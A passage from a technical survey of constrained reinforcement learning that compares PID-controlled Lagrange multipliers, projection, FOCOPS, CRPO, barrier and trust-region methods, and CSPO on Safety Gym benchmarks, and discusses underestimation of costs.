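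Differences between noisy costs are even noisier, so the implementation smooths the proportional and derivative terms and measures the change in cost over 15 updates instead of one. It also divides the policy's objective by 1 + λ, so that a large multiplier changes the direction of the step without making it enormous. At λ = 9, for example, the policy follows 0.1 times the reward gradient minus 0.9 times the cost gradient. Reward and cost have separate critics because a single critic for r − λc, as in RCPO, would go out of date whenever λ jumped.

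### A numerical trace

Suppose the courier starts at p = 1/2, where the cost is 2.5 and the limit is 2. The multiplier λ starts at its optimal value, 4/3. After measuring the cost, the courier updates λ and then changes p by (4 − 3λ)/9. The integral controller has K_I = 0.25, and the proportional-integral (PI) controller adds K_P = 0.5.

| Policy updates so far | Cost, integral only | λ, integral only | Cost, PI | λ, PI |
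|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | 1.46 | 2.50 | 1.71 |
| 3 | 1.90 | 1.57 | 1.82 | 1.33 |
| 6 | 1.49 | 1.23 | 1.92 | 1.29 |
| 9 | 2.05 | 1.09 | 2.02 | 1.33 |
| 12 | 2.52 | 1.41 | 2.01 | 1.34 |

Under integral control the cost falls below the limit by the third update, but λ is still near its peak, so the cost keeps falling. By the time λ has fallen to 1.09, the cost is above the limit again and rising. The cycle takes about twelve updates and never dies out, even though λ started at the right value. The PI controller raises λ more at first, then lowers it as soon as the excess cost is gone. Under PI control the swings shrink by about 29% per update.

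### What the PID experiments found

Stooke and colleagues added the controller to PPO and tested it mainly on four Safety Gym tasks. Most of the evidence is in learning curves. On Doggo's button task with light clutter, they ran an ordinary multiplier with K_I = 0.01 at cost limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200. The cost oscillated, and adding K_P = 1 damped the oscillations.

A higher K_I also damps oscillations, so the ordinary method might only have needed a faster multiplier. Experiments on Doggo's goal task, with dense clutter and a cost limit of 50, tested a wide range of K_I values and averaged four runs per setting. Faster integral control reduced the oscillations but also lowered the return. With K_P at 0.25 or 1, most of the oscillation became indistinguishable from noise for any K_I above 0.0001, and returns stayed relatively high as long as K_I was below 0.1. In all four tasks, the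 proportional term reduced the total excess cost over training when K_I was below 0.1. Above that value, the integral term dominated.

The button task with a limit of 200 suggests why a very fast integral controller loses reward. At K_I = 0.1 the multiplier jumped between extremes during the first 500 updates, so the policy alternated between pursuing reward and avoiding cost. PI control with K_I = 0.001 held the multiplier fairly steady, and the agent could learn from the reward at every update. Adding a derivative term removed the remaining overshoot and made the cost approach the limit more slowly.

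They describe the results as a new state of the art on Safety Gym, but the limits were often looser than in 2019. Only the simplest task, with Point, kept the limit of 25. The limit of 200 on the button task lets Doggo be unsafe on a fifth of all steps. The results show much better control of the cost for a given limit, but are weaker evidence on whether Doggo could learn to walk safely under the original limit. The experiments used PPO-Lagrangian as the baseline and did not compare against CPO again.

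Multiplying every reward by ten also multiplies the ideal λ by ten, which leaves all three gains badly tuned. To prevent this, Stooke and colleagues multiply the cost gradient by ‖∇J‖/‖∇J^C‖, the ratio of the reward gradient's length to the cost gradient's, so that reward and cost have equal influence at λ = 1. When they scaled the rewards up and down by a factor of ten on Point's goal task, the training curves differed dramatically without the correction and were nearly identical with it.

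### Later tests of PID control

While developing a method that shows the agent how much of its cost allowance remains, Sootla and colleagues compared the PID and ordinary versions of TRPO-Lagrangian on a robot arm task and two simplified Safety Gym tasks, Point and Car. Even after considerable tuning, they saw no significant difference in performance, though they credited PID with more stable training. Mean costs were 5.68 with PID and 6.44 with the ordinary multiplier on the arm task, 18.24 and 19.21 on Point, and 13.72 and 16.65 on Car, with almost the same task scores.

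This is weak evidence against PID control. In the two Safety Gym tasks, the limit was the average cost of unconstrained TRPO, about 20. An agent that ignored the cost was already near or below that limit (mean costs of 16.18 and 19.88), so these tasks barely tested either multiplier. The arm task had a limit of 10, which was below unconstrained TRPO's cost of 18.15, but none of the Lagrangian methods converged on it.

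*Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) pointed out that if the limit is tight and the first policies are unsafe, the sum I grows quickly and can keep the penalty too high long after the cost has come down. The paper replaces the sum with a weighted average of recent violations. But while the cost stays at the limit, this average decays to zero and so does the penalty, so a policy that needs a positive λ can settle only at a cost above the limit. With the gains from the trace, the courier needs a permanent excess of (4/3)/(0.25 + 0.5) ≈ 1.78 to sustain λ = 4/3, which is almost the excess from taking the fast route every day.

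Benchmark results from 2025 and 2026 differ on how much PID control helps. *HASARD* (2025), which tests agents that learn from images, found that PPO with PID control consistently met the limits and most often outperformed the other methods. PPO-Lagrangian stayed close to the limits but fluctuated around them, and often earned the lowest reward.

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found that neither the ordinary multiplier nor the controlled one was consistently better. They trained PPO on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with two cost limits each and ten seeds per setting. Average cost at the end of training met the limit in 12 of the 16 cases with the ordinary multiplier and in 9 with the controlled one. On Point's goal task with a limit of 10, the ordinary multiplier ended at a cost of 9.06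 and a return of 6.62, while the controlled one ended at a cost of 27.47 and a return of 22.34. On the button task with a limit of 25, the controlled multiplier had the lower cost, at 24.85 compared with 26.73 for the ordinary one.

But their controller was very weak. They tested only K_P = K_I = 0.0001 with no derivative term, a setting they call the most common in practice. With these values, exceeding the limit by 100 adds only 0.01 to λ through the proportional term, and exceeding it by 20 for a hundred updates adds 0.2 through the integral term. Stooke and colleagues had used K_P values of 0.25 and 1. The study is therefore more informative about typical use than about what PID control can achieve. It also shows how much a ranking can depend on the limit, so a benchmark with only one limit per task, as in 2019, could have favored either method.

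*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the ordinary and PID multipliers with one that uses active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), which continually estimates how the cost is drifting and corrects for it. ADRC also replaces the fixed target d with one that starts at the first policy's cost and moves smoothly to d. The table gives the share of training in which the cost was over the limit, for two tasks and four underlying algorithms, of which DDPG and TD3 are off-policy.

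| Algorithm and task | Ordinary | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, CarPush | 68% | 62% | 42% |
| PPO, RacecarGoal | 81% | 72% | 47% |
| TRPO, CarPush | 55% | 45% | 29% |
| TRPO, RacecarGoal | 64% | 49% | 34% |
| DDPG, CarPush | 66% | 52% | 47% |
| DDPG, RacecarGoal | 71% | 72% | 68% |
| TD3, CarPush | 81% | 70% | 41% |
| TD3, RacecarGoal | 75% | 73% | 71% |

PID control did better than the ordinary multiplier in seven of the eight comparisons, but some of the differences are smaller than the variation between runs. For PPO on RacecarGoal, the standard deviations are 19 and 25 percentage points. For anyone who needs safety during training, the levels matter more than these differences. The cost was over the limit for 45% to 73% of training with PID control, and for at least 29% even with ADRC. Much of ADRC's gain comes from its moving target. In a separate test of PPO on RacecarGoal,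 removing the moving target raised the share of training spent over the limit from 33% to 65%.

The added gains also need tuning, as *CSPO* notes. Tuning is harder when several costs have their own limits, because each multiplier changes the policy that the others are meant to control. *LOCU* (2026) tried gains similar to those of Stooke and colleagues on such a problem, and only a narrow range around K_I = 0.001 kept the costs reasonably steady near their limits.

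## Other ways to enforce the limit at each update, 2019 to 2026

CPO computes its penalty on cost from scratch at each update, so it responds quickly but never corrects for a repeated error. A learned multiplier does correct for repeated errors, but slowly. Since 2019 researchers have looked for update rules that avoid both weaknesses. Some keep CPO's trust region and change how the cost limit enters it. Others return to gradient steps and penalties, which take less computation and are easier to program.

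The two-parameter problem from the CPO update helps to compare these methods. Its trust region is a circle of radius 1 (H is the identity matrix and δ = 0.5), the reward gradient g is (1, 1) and the cost gradient b is (1, 0). c is again the expected cost minus the limit.

### Projection after the reward step

Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020), in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, split the update into two parts. The first is an ordinary TRPO step that ignores the cost. If the resulting policy exceeds the limit, according to the surrogate, the second part moves it to the nearest policy that does not. With q = gᵀH⁻¹g, the TRPO step and the full update are

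u = √(2δ/q) H⁻¹g,

x = u − max(0, (c + b·u)/(bᵀL⁻¹b)) L⁻¹b.

The matrix L defines the distance used to decide what is "nearest". With L = H, the distance is KL divergence, and with L equal to the identity matrix, it is the size of the change in the parameters.

The projection needs no recovery step. If c is 1.5, CPO can only take its recovery step, (−1, 0), which leaves an excess of 0.5 and lowers the reward surrogate by 1. The projected step, (−1.5, 0.71), reaches the limit in one update and lowers the reward surrogate by only 0.79. But its length is 1.66, well outside the trust region, where the estimates of reward and cost are less reliable.

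When the current policy is feasible, the new policy satisfies the same bounds on cost and reward as under CPO, because projecting onto a convex set never moves a point farther from the points already in the set. When the current policy is infeasible, δ in those bounds becomes δ + c²/(2s), where s = bᵀH⁻¹b. In the example, this change raises the value from 0.5 to 1.625 and makes the error term 1.8 times as large. The proofs assume that the set of feasible policies is convex, but Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be.

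Projection can also gain less reward than CPO when the policy is at the limit. Suppose c is 0 and the reward gradient is (3, 1), so that reward and cost increase in nearly the same direction. The TRPO step is (0.95, 0.32), and the projection reduces it to (0, 0.32). CPO takes the step (0, 1), which gains about three times as much reward because it uses the whole trust region for directions that do not raise the cost.

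This disadvantage did not appear in Yang and colleagues' experiments. They used the Circle and Gather tasks of 2017 and two traffic problems, with five runs of each. In one traffic problem, the agent controlled the lights in a grid of streets and could keep a light red for at most 7 seconds in a row. In the other, it drove a group of automated cars through a bottleneck and had to limit how long human drivers moved slowly. Averaged over the tasks, projection had 3.5 times less constraint violation than earlier methods and about 15% more reward. For the same reward, it had 66 times less violation than CPO in Point-Circle and 15 times less in Point-Gather.

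The choice of δ probably favored the projection method. Every method used δ = 0.0001, a hundredth of the value in the original CPO experiments. A CPO recovery step can lower the cost by at most √(2δs), so the smaller δ makes recovery ten times slower. How far a projection can move the policy to get back to the limit does not depend on δ.

The two versions of the projection can change the parameters differently. Suppose H has 4 and 1 on its diagonal, b is (1, 1), and the excess to remove is 1. The KL version moves by (−0.2, −0.8), mostly changing the parameter that affects behavior less, while the other version moves by (−0.5, −0.5). In experiments, the KL version gave steadier gains in reward, and the other met the limits more reliably. Yang and colleagues suggest that a poor estimate of H can send the KL projection in a bad direction.

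### Fitting the network to an ideal policy

Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, start by ignoring the fact that a neural network can represent only some policies. Their method, FOCOPS, solves CPO's problem over all possible policies. If the current policy π is feasible, the solution is

π*(a|s) = π(a|s) exp[(A(s,a) − λA^C(s,a))/κ] / Z(s).

Here A is the reward advantage, λ is the multiplier on cost, and Z(s) makes the probabilities in each state add up to 1. The number κ controls how far the new policy departs from the old one. (The FOCOPS paper writes ν for λ and λ for κ.) The update raises the probability of actions with a high reward advantage and lowers it for those with a high cost advantage.

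For example, suppose the courier takes the fast route half the time, with λ = 2 and κ = 2. The fast route has a reward advantage of 2 and a cost advantage of 1.5, so its penalized advantage is 2 − 2 × 1.5 = −1. The slow route has a penalized advantage of +1. Dividing these by κ and exponentiating gives 0.61 and 1.65, so the new probability of taking the fast route is 0.61/(0.61 + 1.65) = 0.27. The expected cost falls from 2.5 to 1.81, below the limit of 2.

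The second stage trains the network to imitate π* by reducing the KL divergence between the two, averaged over the visited states. For a network policy π_θ, the gradient of this loss in one state is

∇D_KL(π_θ‖π) − (1/κ) E[ (∇π_θ(a|s)/π(a|s)) (A − λA^C) ],

with actions drawn from π. The first term holds the network near the current policy, and the second moves it toward actions with a high penalized advantage. Both can be estimated from data the learner already has, without H or conjugate gradients. To keep the changes small, the program skips any state in which the KL divergence already exceeds δ.

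The ideal policy π* satisfies the same bound on cost as a CPO update, but the program never constructs it exactly. Finding the right λ and κ would require Z(s), a sum or integral over all actions in every state. Zhang and colleagues therefore fix κ after trying several values, and update λ with the ordinary rule for a learned multiplier, capped at a chosen maximum. They derive this rule from the dual problem by treating the average cost advantage under π* as zero. That average is exactly zero under π, and π* is close to π. As with other learned multipliers, λ responds to the cost with a lag. FOCOPS changes the loss for the policy. For small policy changes, this loss leads to the step (1/κ)H⁻¹(g − λb), which has the same form as CPO's.

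FOCOPS is simpler than CPO and makes fewer approximations. It avoids the errors from linearizing the problem and inverting H, but it still has sampling errors. Zhang and colleagues found that it performed better than CPO on a set of simulated movement tasks while roughly meeting the limits.

### Switching between reward and cost

Xu, Lang and Lan (2021), in *CRPO*, dispense with the multiplier. At each iteration their learner estimates the expected cost and takes one of two steps:

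if J^C ≤ d + η, one step to increase J;

otherwise, one step to decrease J^C.

The number η is a small tolerance. If several costs are over their limits, the learner can reduce any one of them. Each step can use any ordinary method, such as TRPO or PPO, so the rule needs very little new code. It also responds immediately when a cost rises or falls, without the lag of a multiplier.

The guarantee is for steps along the natural policy gradient, the direction H⁻¹g that TRPO also follows. After T iterations, the shortfall from the best feasible reward and the violation of the limit are both of order 1/√T, so halving them takes four times as many iterations. Xu and colleagues cite a result for a learned multiplier with function approximation in which the violation shrinks only as 1/T^(1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many iterations. Their own proof was the first to show that a method without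 multipliers converges to the best feasible policy rather than a local optimum.

The guarantee is also more useful in that it covers the single policy CRPO returns, while guarantees for learned multipliers often cover only an average over many policies. CRPO draws this policy at random from the iterations that passed the cost test, all of which had an estimated cost of at most d + η. Training is still not safe, because the learner also runs the policies that fail the test.

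Switching can be slow when reward and cost conflict. In the two-parameter problem, a reward step raises the cost by 0.71 and a cost step lowers it by 1, so about 59% of the steps near the limit are reward steps. Reward rises by 0.41 per update on average, compared with 1 for CPO, which moves along the limit. Shorter steps make the cost swing less around the limit but don't change the ratio between these two gains. Xu and colleagues nevertheless found that CRPO clearly outperformed learned multipliers in their experiments, and that the choice of η made little difference.

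### Barriers and exact penalties

Another family changes the objective so that an unconstrained method will stay within the limit. Interior-point policy optimization (IPO), which Liu, Ding and Liu introduced in 2019, adds a logarithmic barrier,

(1/t) log(d − J^C),

to PPO's objective. The barrier falls to minus infinity as the cost approaches the limit. For the courier, IPO would maximize 6 + 4p + (1/t) log(1 − 3p), which gives p = 1/3 − 1/(4t). With t = 10 the expected cost is 1.93 and the reward is 7.23, which is 0.1 below the best feasible reward. A larger t reduces this loss but makes the barrier steeper. The logarithm is also undefined for an infeasible policy, so the learner needs a feasible one to start from.

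Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization (P3O), from 2022, subtracts k·max(0, J^C − d) from the objective, which penalizes only the excess over the limit. This removes the ambiguity that made a fixed penalty on all cost fail for the courier. With k = 2, the objective rises with p until p = 1/3 and then falls, so the best feasible policy is the only optimum. The same holds for any k above the optimal multiplier, which is 4/3 here. With a smaller k, the courier goes fast every day. The designer does not know the optimal multiplier in advance, and according to *CSPO*, a very large k amplifies errors in the gradient estimates.

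Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization (2025) likewise adds a barrier term as the policy nears the limit. It shares the abbreviation PCPO with Projection-Based CPO. In the benchmarks described below, PCPO refers to Projection-Based CPO.

### A trust region of safe policies

Adding a barrier to the objective shifts the optimum. *Embedding Safety into RL* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) keeps the objective unchanged and puts the barrier into the trust region instead. Its method, C-TRPO, changes the measure of distance between policies so that any policy that exceeds the cost limit is infinitely far away.

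Let m = d − J^C be the current policy's margin below the limit, and let a be the surrogate's prediction of how much the new policy will raise the cost. The distance is

D̄ + β[ (m − a) log((m − a)/m) + a ],

where D̄ is the average KL divergence, and it is infinite if a exceeds m. The update maximizes the reward surrogate while keeping this distance at or below δ. The number β sets the strength of the added term. As β shrinks to zero, the update approaches CPO's.

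In practice, C-TRPO solves this problem the way TRPO does, with H replaced by

H_C = H + (β/m) b bᵀ.

The added matrix shortens the trust region in the direction that changes the cost, and more so as the margin shrinks. With β = 1 and a policy 0.2 below the limit in the two-parameter problem, H_C has 6 and 1 on its diagonal. The step is (0.15, 0.93), which leaves a margin of 0.05. CPO's step, (0.20, 0.98), uses all of the margin.

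A step computed with the approximation can still cross the limit. With g = (3, 1), the step is (0.32, 0.63), although the margin is only 0.2, so the line search has to shorten it. The formula above, which the experiments used, also stays finite at the limit, where the added term equals βm. If βm is small compared with δ, the trust region can therefore extend to the estimated limit. A logarithmic barrier would keep the policy strictly below it.

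If a policy exceeds the limit, C-TRPO minimizes the cost alone, as in CPO's recovery step. It resumes maximizing reward only when the cost has fallen to a set fraction of the limit, 80% in the experiments. This prevents the learner from switching back and forth at the limit.

The first guarantee is CPO's bound on the next policy's cost, with δ reduced by the amount the added term uses. The second applies to an idealized learner with exact gradients, infinitely small steps, finitely many states and actions, and a policy class that can represent every policy. If this learner starts from a feasible policy, it stays feasible and converges to an optimal feasible policy. A real learner takes finite steps from noisy estimates, so how often it exceeds the limit has to be measured in experiments.

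### Cost regret

To measure violations during training, Milosevic and colleagues use cost regret,

Σₖ max(0, J^C(πₖ) − d),

summed over all policies πₖ in the training run. Like the total that Stooke and colleagues used, it counts only the excess over the limit. They compared C-TRPO with nine baselines on eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, with five seeds and 10 million steps per run. Four are movement tasks, in which the robot earns reward for distance and incurs a cost for excessive speed. The other four are navigation tasks with unsafe areas or objects. The table shows cost regret on two of each kind.

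| Method | Ant | Half-cheetah | PointGoal | CarButton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-TRPO | 244 | 105 | 2,460 | 6,300 |
| CPO | 1,324 | 1,142 | 2,532 | 6,067 |
| Projection-Based CPO | 251 | 81 | 2,674 | 7,334 |
| P3O | 11 | 228 | 1,215 | 12,134 |
| FOCOPS | 2,258 | 3,473 | 5,918 | 11,359 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 2,774 | 2,547 | 4,095 | 10,343 |

C-TRPO had lower regret than CPO on six of the eight tasks, and similar returns on most of them. Its regret was a fifth of CPO's on Ant and an eleventh on the half-cheetah. The two methods had nearly the same regret on PointGoal, and C-TRPO did slightly worse on CarButton. At the end of training, its cost was still above the usual limit of 25 on three of the four navigation tasks, reaching 36.8 on CarButton. These violations don't show in averages over all eight tasks, on which C-TRPO looks safe.

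Projection-Based CPO also had low regret on the movement tasks, but it earned much less reward. Its return on Ant was 1,710, compared with 3,107 for CPO and 3,099 for C-TRPO. Yang and colleagues found the opposite for reward. The lower return is consistent with the calculation in which projection shortens the step and leaves the spare length unused. P3O had very low regret and a high return on Ant, but its return on PointGoal was 5.7, compared with 20.9 for C-TRPO.

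Milosevic and colleagues tested C-TRPO's two new parts separately. Delaying the switch back to optimizing reward made both CPO and C-TRPO safer. C-TRPO without the delay still had lower regret than CPO with it, so the altered trust region accounts for part of the improvement. In another test, on Ant, regret rose as they added more random noise to the cost critic's estimates.

### Scaling the correction by steepness

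*CSPO*, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, keeps the learned multiplier and adds a correction that acts only above the limit. The method, Constraint-Sensitive Policy Optimization, starts from the shortest change in the parameters that would bring the estimated cost back to the limit. That change is −(c/‖b‖²)b. Because the estimates are noisy, CSPO aims to remove only a fraction α of the excess. It adds a quadratic penalty,

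(αw/2) max(0, c)², with w = 1/‖b‖²,

and in this expression c is the surrogate excess, which changes as the policy changes. The policy then follows the gradient

g − (λ + αw max(0, c)) b.

The term in parentheses acts as a multiplier that increases abruptly as soon as the policy exceeds the limit, while λ keeps adapting.

Dividing by ‖b‖² matters because the same change in the parameters can affect cost much more in some places than in others. With a fixed quadratic penalty, the correction would overshoot where the cost is steep and be too weak where it is flat. The division also makes the correction independent of the units of cost. If every cost were ten times larger, c and b would both be ten times larger and w a hundred times smaller, so the correction would be the same. Multiplying every reward by ten, however, makes g ten times longer and leaves the correction unchanged, so the correction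 has a tenth of its former influence relative to g.

The penalty and its gradient are zero for every feasible policy, so the modified problem has the same KKT points (solutions of the standard conditions for a constrained optimum) as the original. A second result is that a sufficiently small step reduces any excess above a threshold proportional to 1/α. In the two-parameter problem with λ = 0 and α = 0.85, the correction outweighs the effect of the reward only if c is above 1/0.85 ≈ 1.18. For smaller violations, CSPO still depends on λ. The paper also bounds the number of updates needed to come within ε of satisfying the KKT conditions. The bound grows as 1/ε⁶, so halving ε multiplies it by 64.

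The implementation estimates w once per round of data, restricts it to a preset range and smooths it over time. The restriction and smoothing may matter a lot, because the paper's two listings of the algorithm differ on whether b includes the surrogate's factor of 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, this difference changes w by a factor of 10,000 before the restriction applies.

### How fast the cost comes back down

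*CSPO* compares its method with eleven baselines on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks, five for movement and four for navigation, using five seeds and a cost limit of 25. Each run has 500 updates of 20,000 steps. Besides final return and cost, the paper uses three measures of recovery. Time to safety is the number of updates from the start of a violation until the cost is back within the limit. Reward preservation is the return after the violation divided by the return before it. Violation frequency is the share of updates with a cost above the limit, excluding the first 30% of training.

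The paper shows violation frequency only in a plot, but it also lists the number of violations, which appears to count updates where the cost exceeded the limit. The table includes two of the nine tasks. APPO (2023) combines a learned multiplier with a quadratic penalty of fixed strength.

| Method | PointGoal: time to safety | Reward preserved | Violations | Half-cheetah: time to safety | Reward preserved | Violations |
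|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSPO | 3.1 | 1.00 | 66 | 8.2 | 1.00 | 40 |
| APPO | 4.1 | 1.00 | 116 | 3.2 | 1.00 | 84 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 7.1 | 1.00 | 112 | 26.3 | 1.01 | 110 |
| PPO with PID control | 6.5 | 0.99 | 144 | 9.3 | 1.00 | 118 |
| FOCOPS | 21.5 | 0.99 | 215 | 35.7 | 1.02 | 117 |

On PointGoal, CSPO returned to the limit in less than half the time PPO-Lagrangian took. It still needed 3.1 updates of 20,000 steps, which is about 60 episodes under policies that exceed the limit. CSPO was over the limit in 13% of updates if its 66 violations cover the whole run, or 19% if they cover only the last 70%. The figures for PPO-Lagrangian are 22% and 32%.

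CSPO had the shortest time to safety on six of the nine tasks. APPO was faster on the other three: Ant, the humanoid and the half-cheetah. On these three, CSPO took longer to reach safety after violations where the cost was steep than after those where it was flat (6.2 updates against 2.3 on the humanoid). The paper attributes this to deliberate caution, although the formula aims to remove the same fraction of the excess in both cases. CSPO had the fewest violations on five of the nine tasks. On the humanoid it had 101, compared with 79 for FOCOPS and 36 for CUP (2022), a related projection method.

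Reward preservation separates the methods less clearly, since it was close to 1 for most of them on most tasks. It also somewhat favors slow recovery, because returns tend to rise during training. For example, FOCOPS scored 1.02 on the half-cheetah after violations that lasted 36 updates on average.

### One infeasible policy, several steps

The next table applies these rules to the two-parameter problem when the policy is 0.5 above the limit. For rules with a learned multiplier, λ is 1, the correct value for a policy exactly at the limit. FOCOPS has κ = √2, which would make its step as long as TRPO's if λ were zero. The steps for the plain multiplier and CSPO have length 1, and P3O's step is the best for its objective among steps of length at most 1.

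| Rule | Step | Change in reward surrogate | Excess after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | (−0.50, 0.87) | +0.37 | 0 |
| Projection-Based CPO | (−0.50, 0.71) | +0.21 | 0 |
| P3O, k = 2 | (−0.50, 0.87) | +0.37 | 0 |
| CRPO and C-TRPO | (−1, 0) | −1 | −0.5 |
| Plain multiplier | (0, 1) | +1 | 0.5 |
| FOCOPS | (0, 0.71) | +0.71 | 0.5 |
| CSPO, α = 0.85 | (−0.39, 0.92) | +0.53 | 0.11 |

The plain multiplier and FOCOPS leave the excess unchanged because λ = 1 exactly cancels the reward's pull toward higher cost. They will reduce the cost only after λ rises further. CSPO's correction raises the effective multiplier to 1.43 at once, which removes most of the excess. P3O matches CPO because k = 2 is above CPO's multiplier of 1.58. At an excess of 0.99, CPO's multiplier would be 8, and k = 2 would be too small.

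CRPO and C-TRPO lose the most reward, but only their step leaves room for error. The calculations assume exact knowledge of the excess and the cost gradient. If the true cost were 0.2 higher than predicted, every other policy in the table would be above the limit, while their policy would still be 0.3 below it.

### Does any family win consistently?

CSPO and C-TRPO both do well in their own papers, but neither result establishes a general ranking. Among methods with a final cost of at most 25, TRPO-Lagrangian had the highest return on three of the eight tasks tested by Milosevic and colleagues, PPO-Lagrangian on two, and C-TRPO and P3O on one each. The final returns of IPO, PID control and PPO-Lagrangian were within 2% of one another on the eighth task, the humanoid. The older multiplier methods thus often ended with the best feasible policy, even though they had exceeded the limit for more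 of training.

On its four navigation tasks, CSPO outperformed every baseline that met the cost limit. Its lead on PointGoal was small, 23.8 against 23.1 for APPO, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped. On the half-cheetah it scored 2,008, well behind FOCOPS (2,871), PID control (2,798) and C-TRPO (2,749), all of which also met the limit.

Comparing the two papers shows how much such results depend on the set-up. Both used Safety-Gymnasium, 10 million steps and five seeds, and they share several methods and tasks. The CSPO experiments ran every method in the OmniSafe library. Each entry below gives the final return, with the final cost in parentheses.

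| Method | PointGoal, 2025 | PointGoal, 2026 | Hopper, 2025 | Hopper, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | 6.6 (25.6) | 23.4 (27.5) | 1,535 (24.9) | 186 (27.1) |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 9.4 (22.5) | 21.8 (22.0) | 240 (38.8) | 607 (22.6) |
| PPO with PID control | 6.1 (21.8) | 6.4 (25.1) | 1,658 (18.6) | 1,579 (21.4) |
| CPO | 20.4 (28.2) | 22.6 (26.9) | 1,696 (25.7) | 1,639 (28.1) |
| Projection-Based CPO | 18.8 (28.9) | 19.8 (27.1) | 1,285 (27.8) | 1,113 (22.5) |
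| C-TRPO | 20.9 (29.6) | 19.3 (24.8) | 1,669 (20.4) | 1,597 (23.2) |

IPO's return in the 2026 paper is three and a half times the earlier figure on PointGoal, but less than an eighth of it on Hopper. PPO-Lagrangian's return more than doubled on both tasks. These changes are larger than most of the differences between methods within either paper. They are probably caused by differences in settings such as the learning rate, the penalty factor and the starting value of the multiplier, though differences in code may also contribute.

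The returns of the three trust-region methods changed much less, by at most 14% on these two tasks. These methods compute the length of each step from δ and need no learning rate for the policy, so there is less to tune. For an engineer who can do only a few trial runs, this reliability may matter more than a slightly higher score. But it does not ensure feasibility, as CPO ended above the limit in all four of its entries.

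Tuning also differs within each paper. CSPO used α = 0.3 for navigation and 0.85 for movement, while each baseline had one configuration for all tasks. An automatic rule that sets α from the size of the violation controlled cost similarly, but did not consistently earn more reward than a well-tuned fixed value. C-TRPO used the same β and the same 80% threshold everywhere, which makes its comparison somewhat stricter. PID control had a return of about 6 on PointGoal in both papers, against more than 20 for the leading methods. Spoor and colleagues had already found that the usual PID gains are very weak, so poor tuning carried over from one paper to the next may also explain this low return.

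## Errors in the estimated cost, 2019 to 2026

Every update rule described so far relies on an estimate of J^C, so a policy can exceed the limit even when its estimated cost does not. If the limit is 25, the estimate 20 and the true expected cost 30, CPO will allow updates that raise the cost further, and a learned multiplier will fall when it should rise. These errors do more harm because the estimates tend to be too low. This happens partly because unsafe events are rare and partly because optimization favors policies whose cost the learner has underestimated.

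### Rare costs in small batches

The policy from the earlier example has an accident with a cost of 200 in one episode out of a hundred on average, and no cost otherwise. Its expected cost is therefore 2, above a limit of 1. A batch of 30 episodes, the size used in the Safety Gym experiments with Point and Car, has a 74% chance of containing no accident. The measured cost is then zero, and nothing in the batch shows which actions lead to accidents. If the batch contains one accident, the measured cost is 6.7.

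A slowly changing multiplier will still drift upward, but CPO will treat this policy as feasible in about three updates out of four.

Learning the cost function can add to the error. Li and colleagues infer costs from preferences and point out that the standard Bradley–Terry preference model produces a symmetric cost distribution, while true costs have a long upper tail. The mean cost under the model can therefore fall below the limit when the true mean is above it.

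*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives an extreme example. A safe action has a reward and cost of 0, an unsafe action has a reward and cost of 1, and the limit is 0. The cost predictor's training data contain no unsafe events, so it predicts zero cost for both actions. The agent takes the unsafe action, and the multiplier λ rises at every update because the measured cost is above the limit. But the penalty is λ times the predicted cost, which remains zero, so the policy never changes. The predictor in that paper is part of a learned model of the environment, but a critic would fail in the same way as long as its data lacked the unsafe event.

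### Selection by the optimizer

Suppose five candidate policies all have a true expected cost of 27, slightly above a limit of 25, and the learner's estimates are 31, 24, 28, 20 and 32. The estimates average 27, which matches the true cost. But an optimizer that minimizes estimated cost will choose the fourth policy, whose estimate is 5 below the limit even though its true cost is 2 above it. New estimates of that policy's cost would average 27.

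The error in the lowest estimated cost grows with the number of candidate policies. If every candidate has a true cost of 27 and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard error of 4.6 (30 episodes with a standard deviation of 25), the lowest estimate averages 21.7 among five candidates and 15.5 among a hundred. A single candidate has a 33% chance of appearing feasible, but the chance that at least one of five does is 87%. Using four times as many episodes would halve the standard error.

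An optimizer that maximizes only reward has the same problem. If it picks the highest-reward policy among those whose estimated cost is within the bound, any of those policies that actually violates the bound must have an underestimated cost.

### Critics that learn from their own predictions

An on-policy learner measures its chosen policy again in the next batch, which corrects the estimate of J^C. In a critic, the error can persist. The usual training target for the predicted cost Q^C(s,a) is c + γQ^C(s′,a′), where a′ is the policy's action in the next state. A policy trained to reduce predicted cost will tend to choose an a′ whose cost the critic underestimates. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, write this as

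E[ min (Q^C + noise) ] ≤ min Q^C,

where the minimum is over actions and the noise averages zero for each one. With four actions that all have a future cost of 10, and noise with a standard deviation of 2, the lowest prediction averages 7.9.

The critic then passes this error back to earlier states. If selection lowers the prediction by e in every state, the critic's total bias B satisfies B = γ(B − e), which gives B = −γe/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, an error of only 0.02 per step makes the predicted cost about 2 too low. (Real policies also pursue reward, so they do not always choose the action with the lowest predicted cost.)

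Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* that estimation errors matter more for costs than for rewards. Subtracting 5 from every predicted reward leaves the ranking of actions unchanged, but subtracting 5 from every predicted cost effectively raises the limit by 5 if the multiplier is updated using the critic's predictions. This uniform error affects CPO less, because CPO uses the costs observed in episodes to measure how far the policy exceeds the limit, and a constant nearly cancels out of the cost advantages. Errors that differ between states can still affect CPO.

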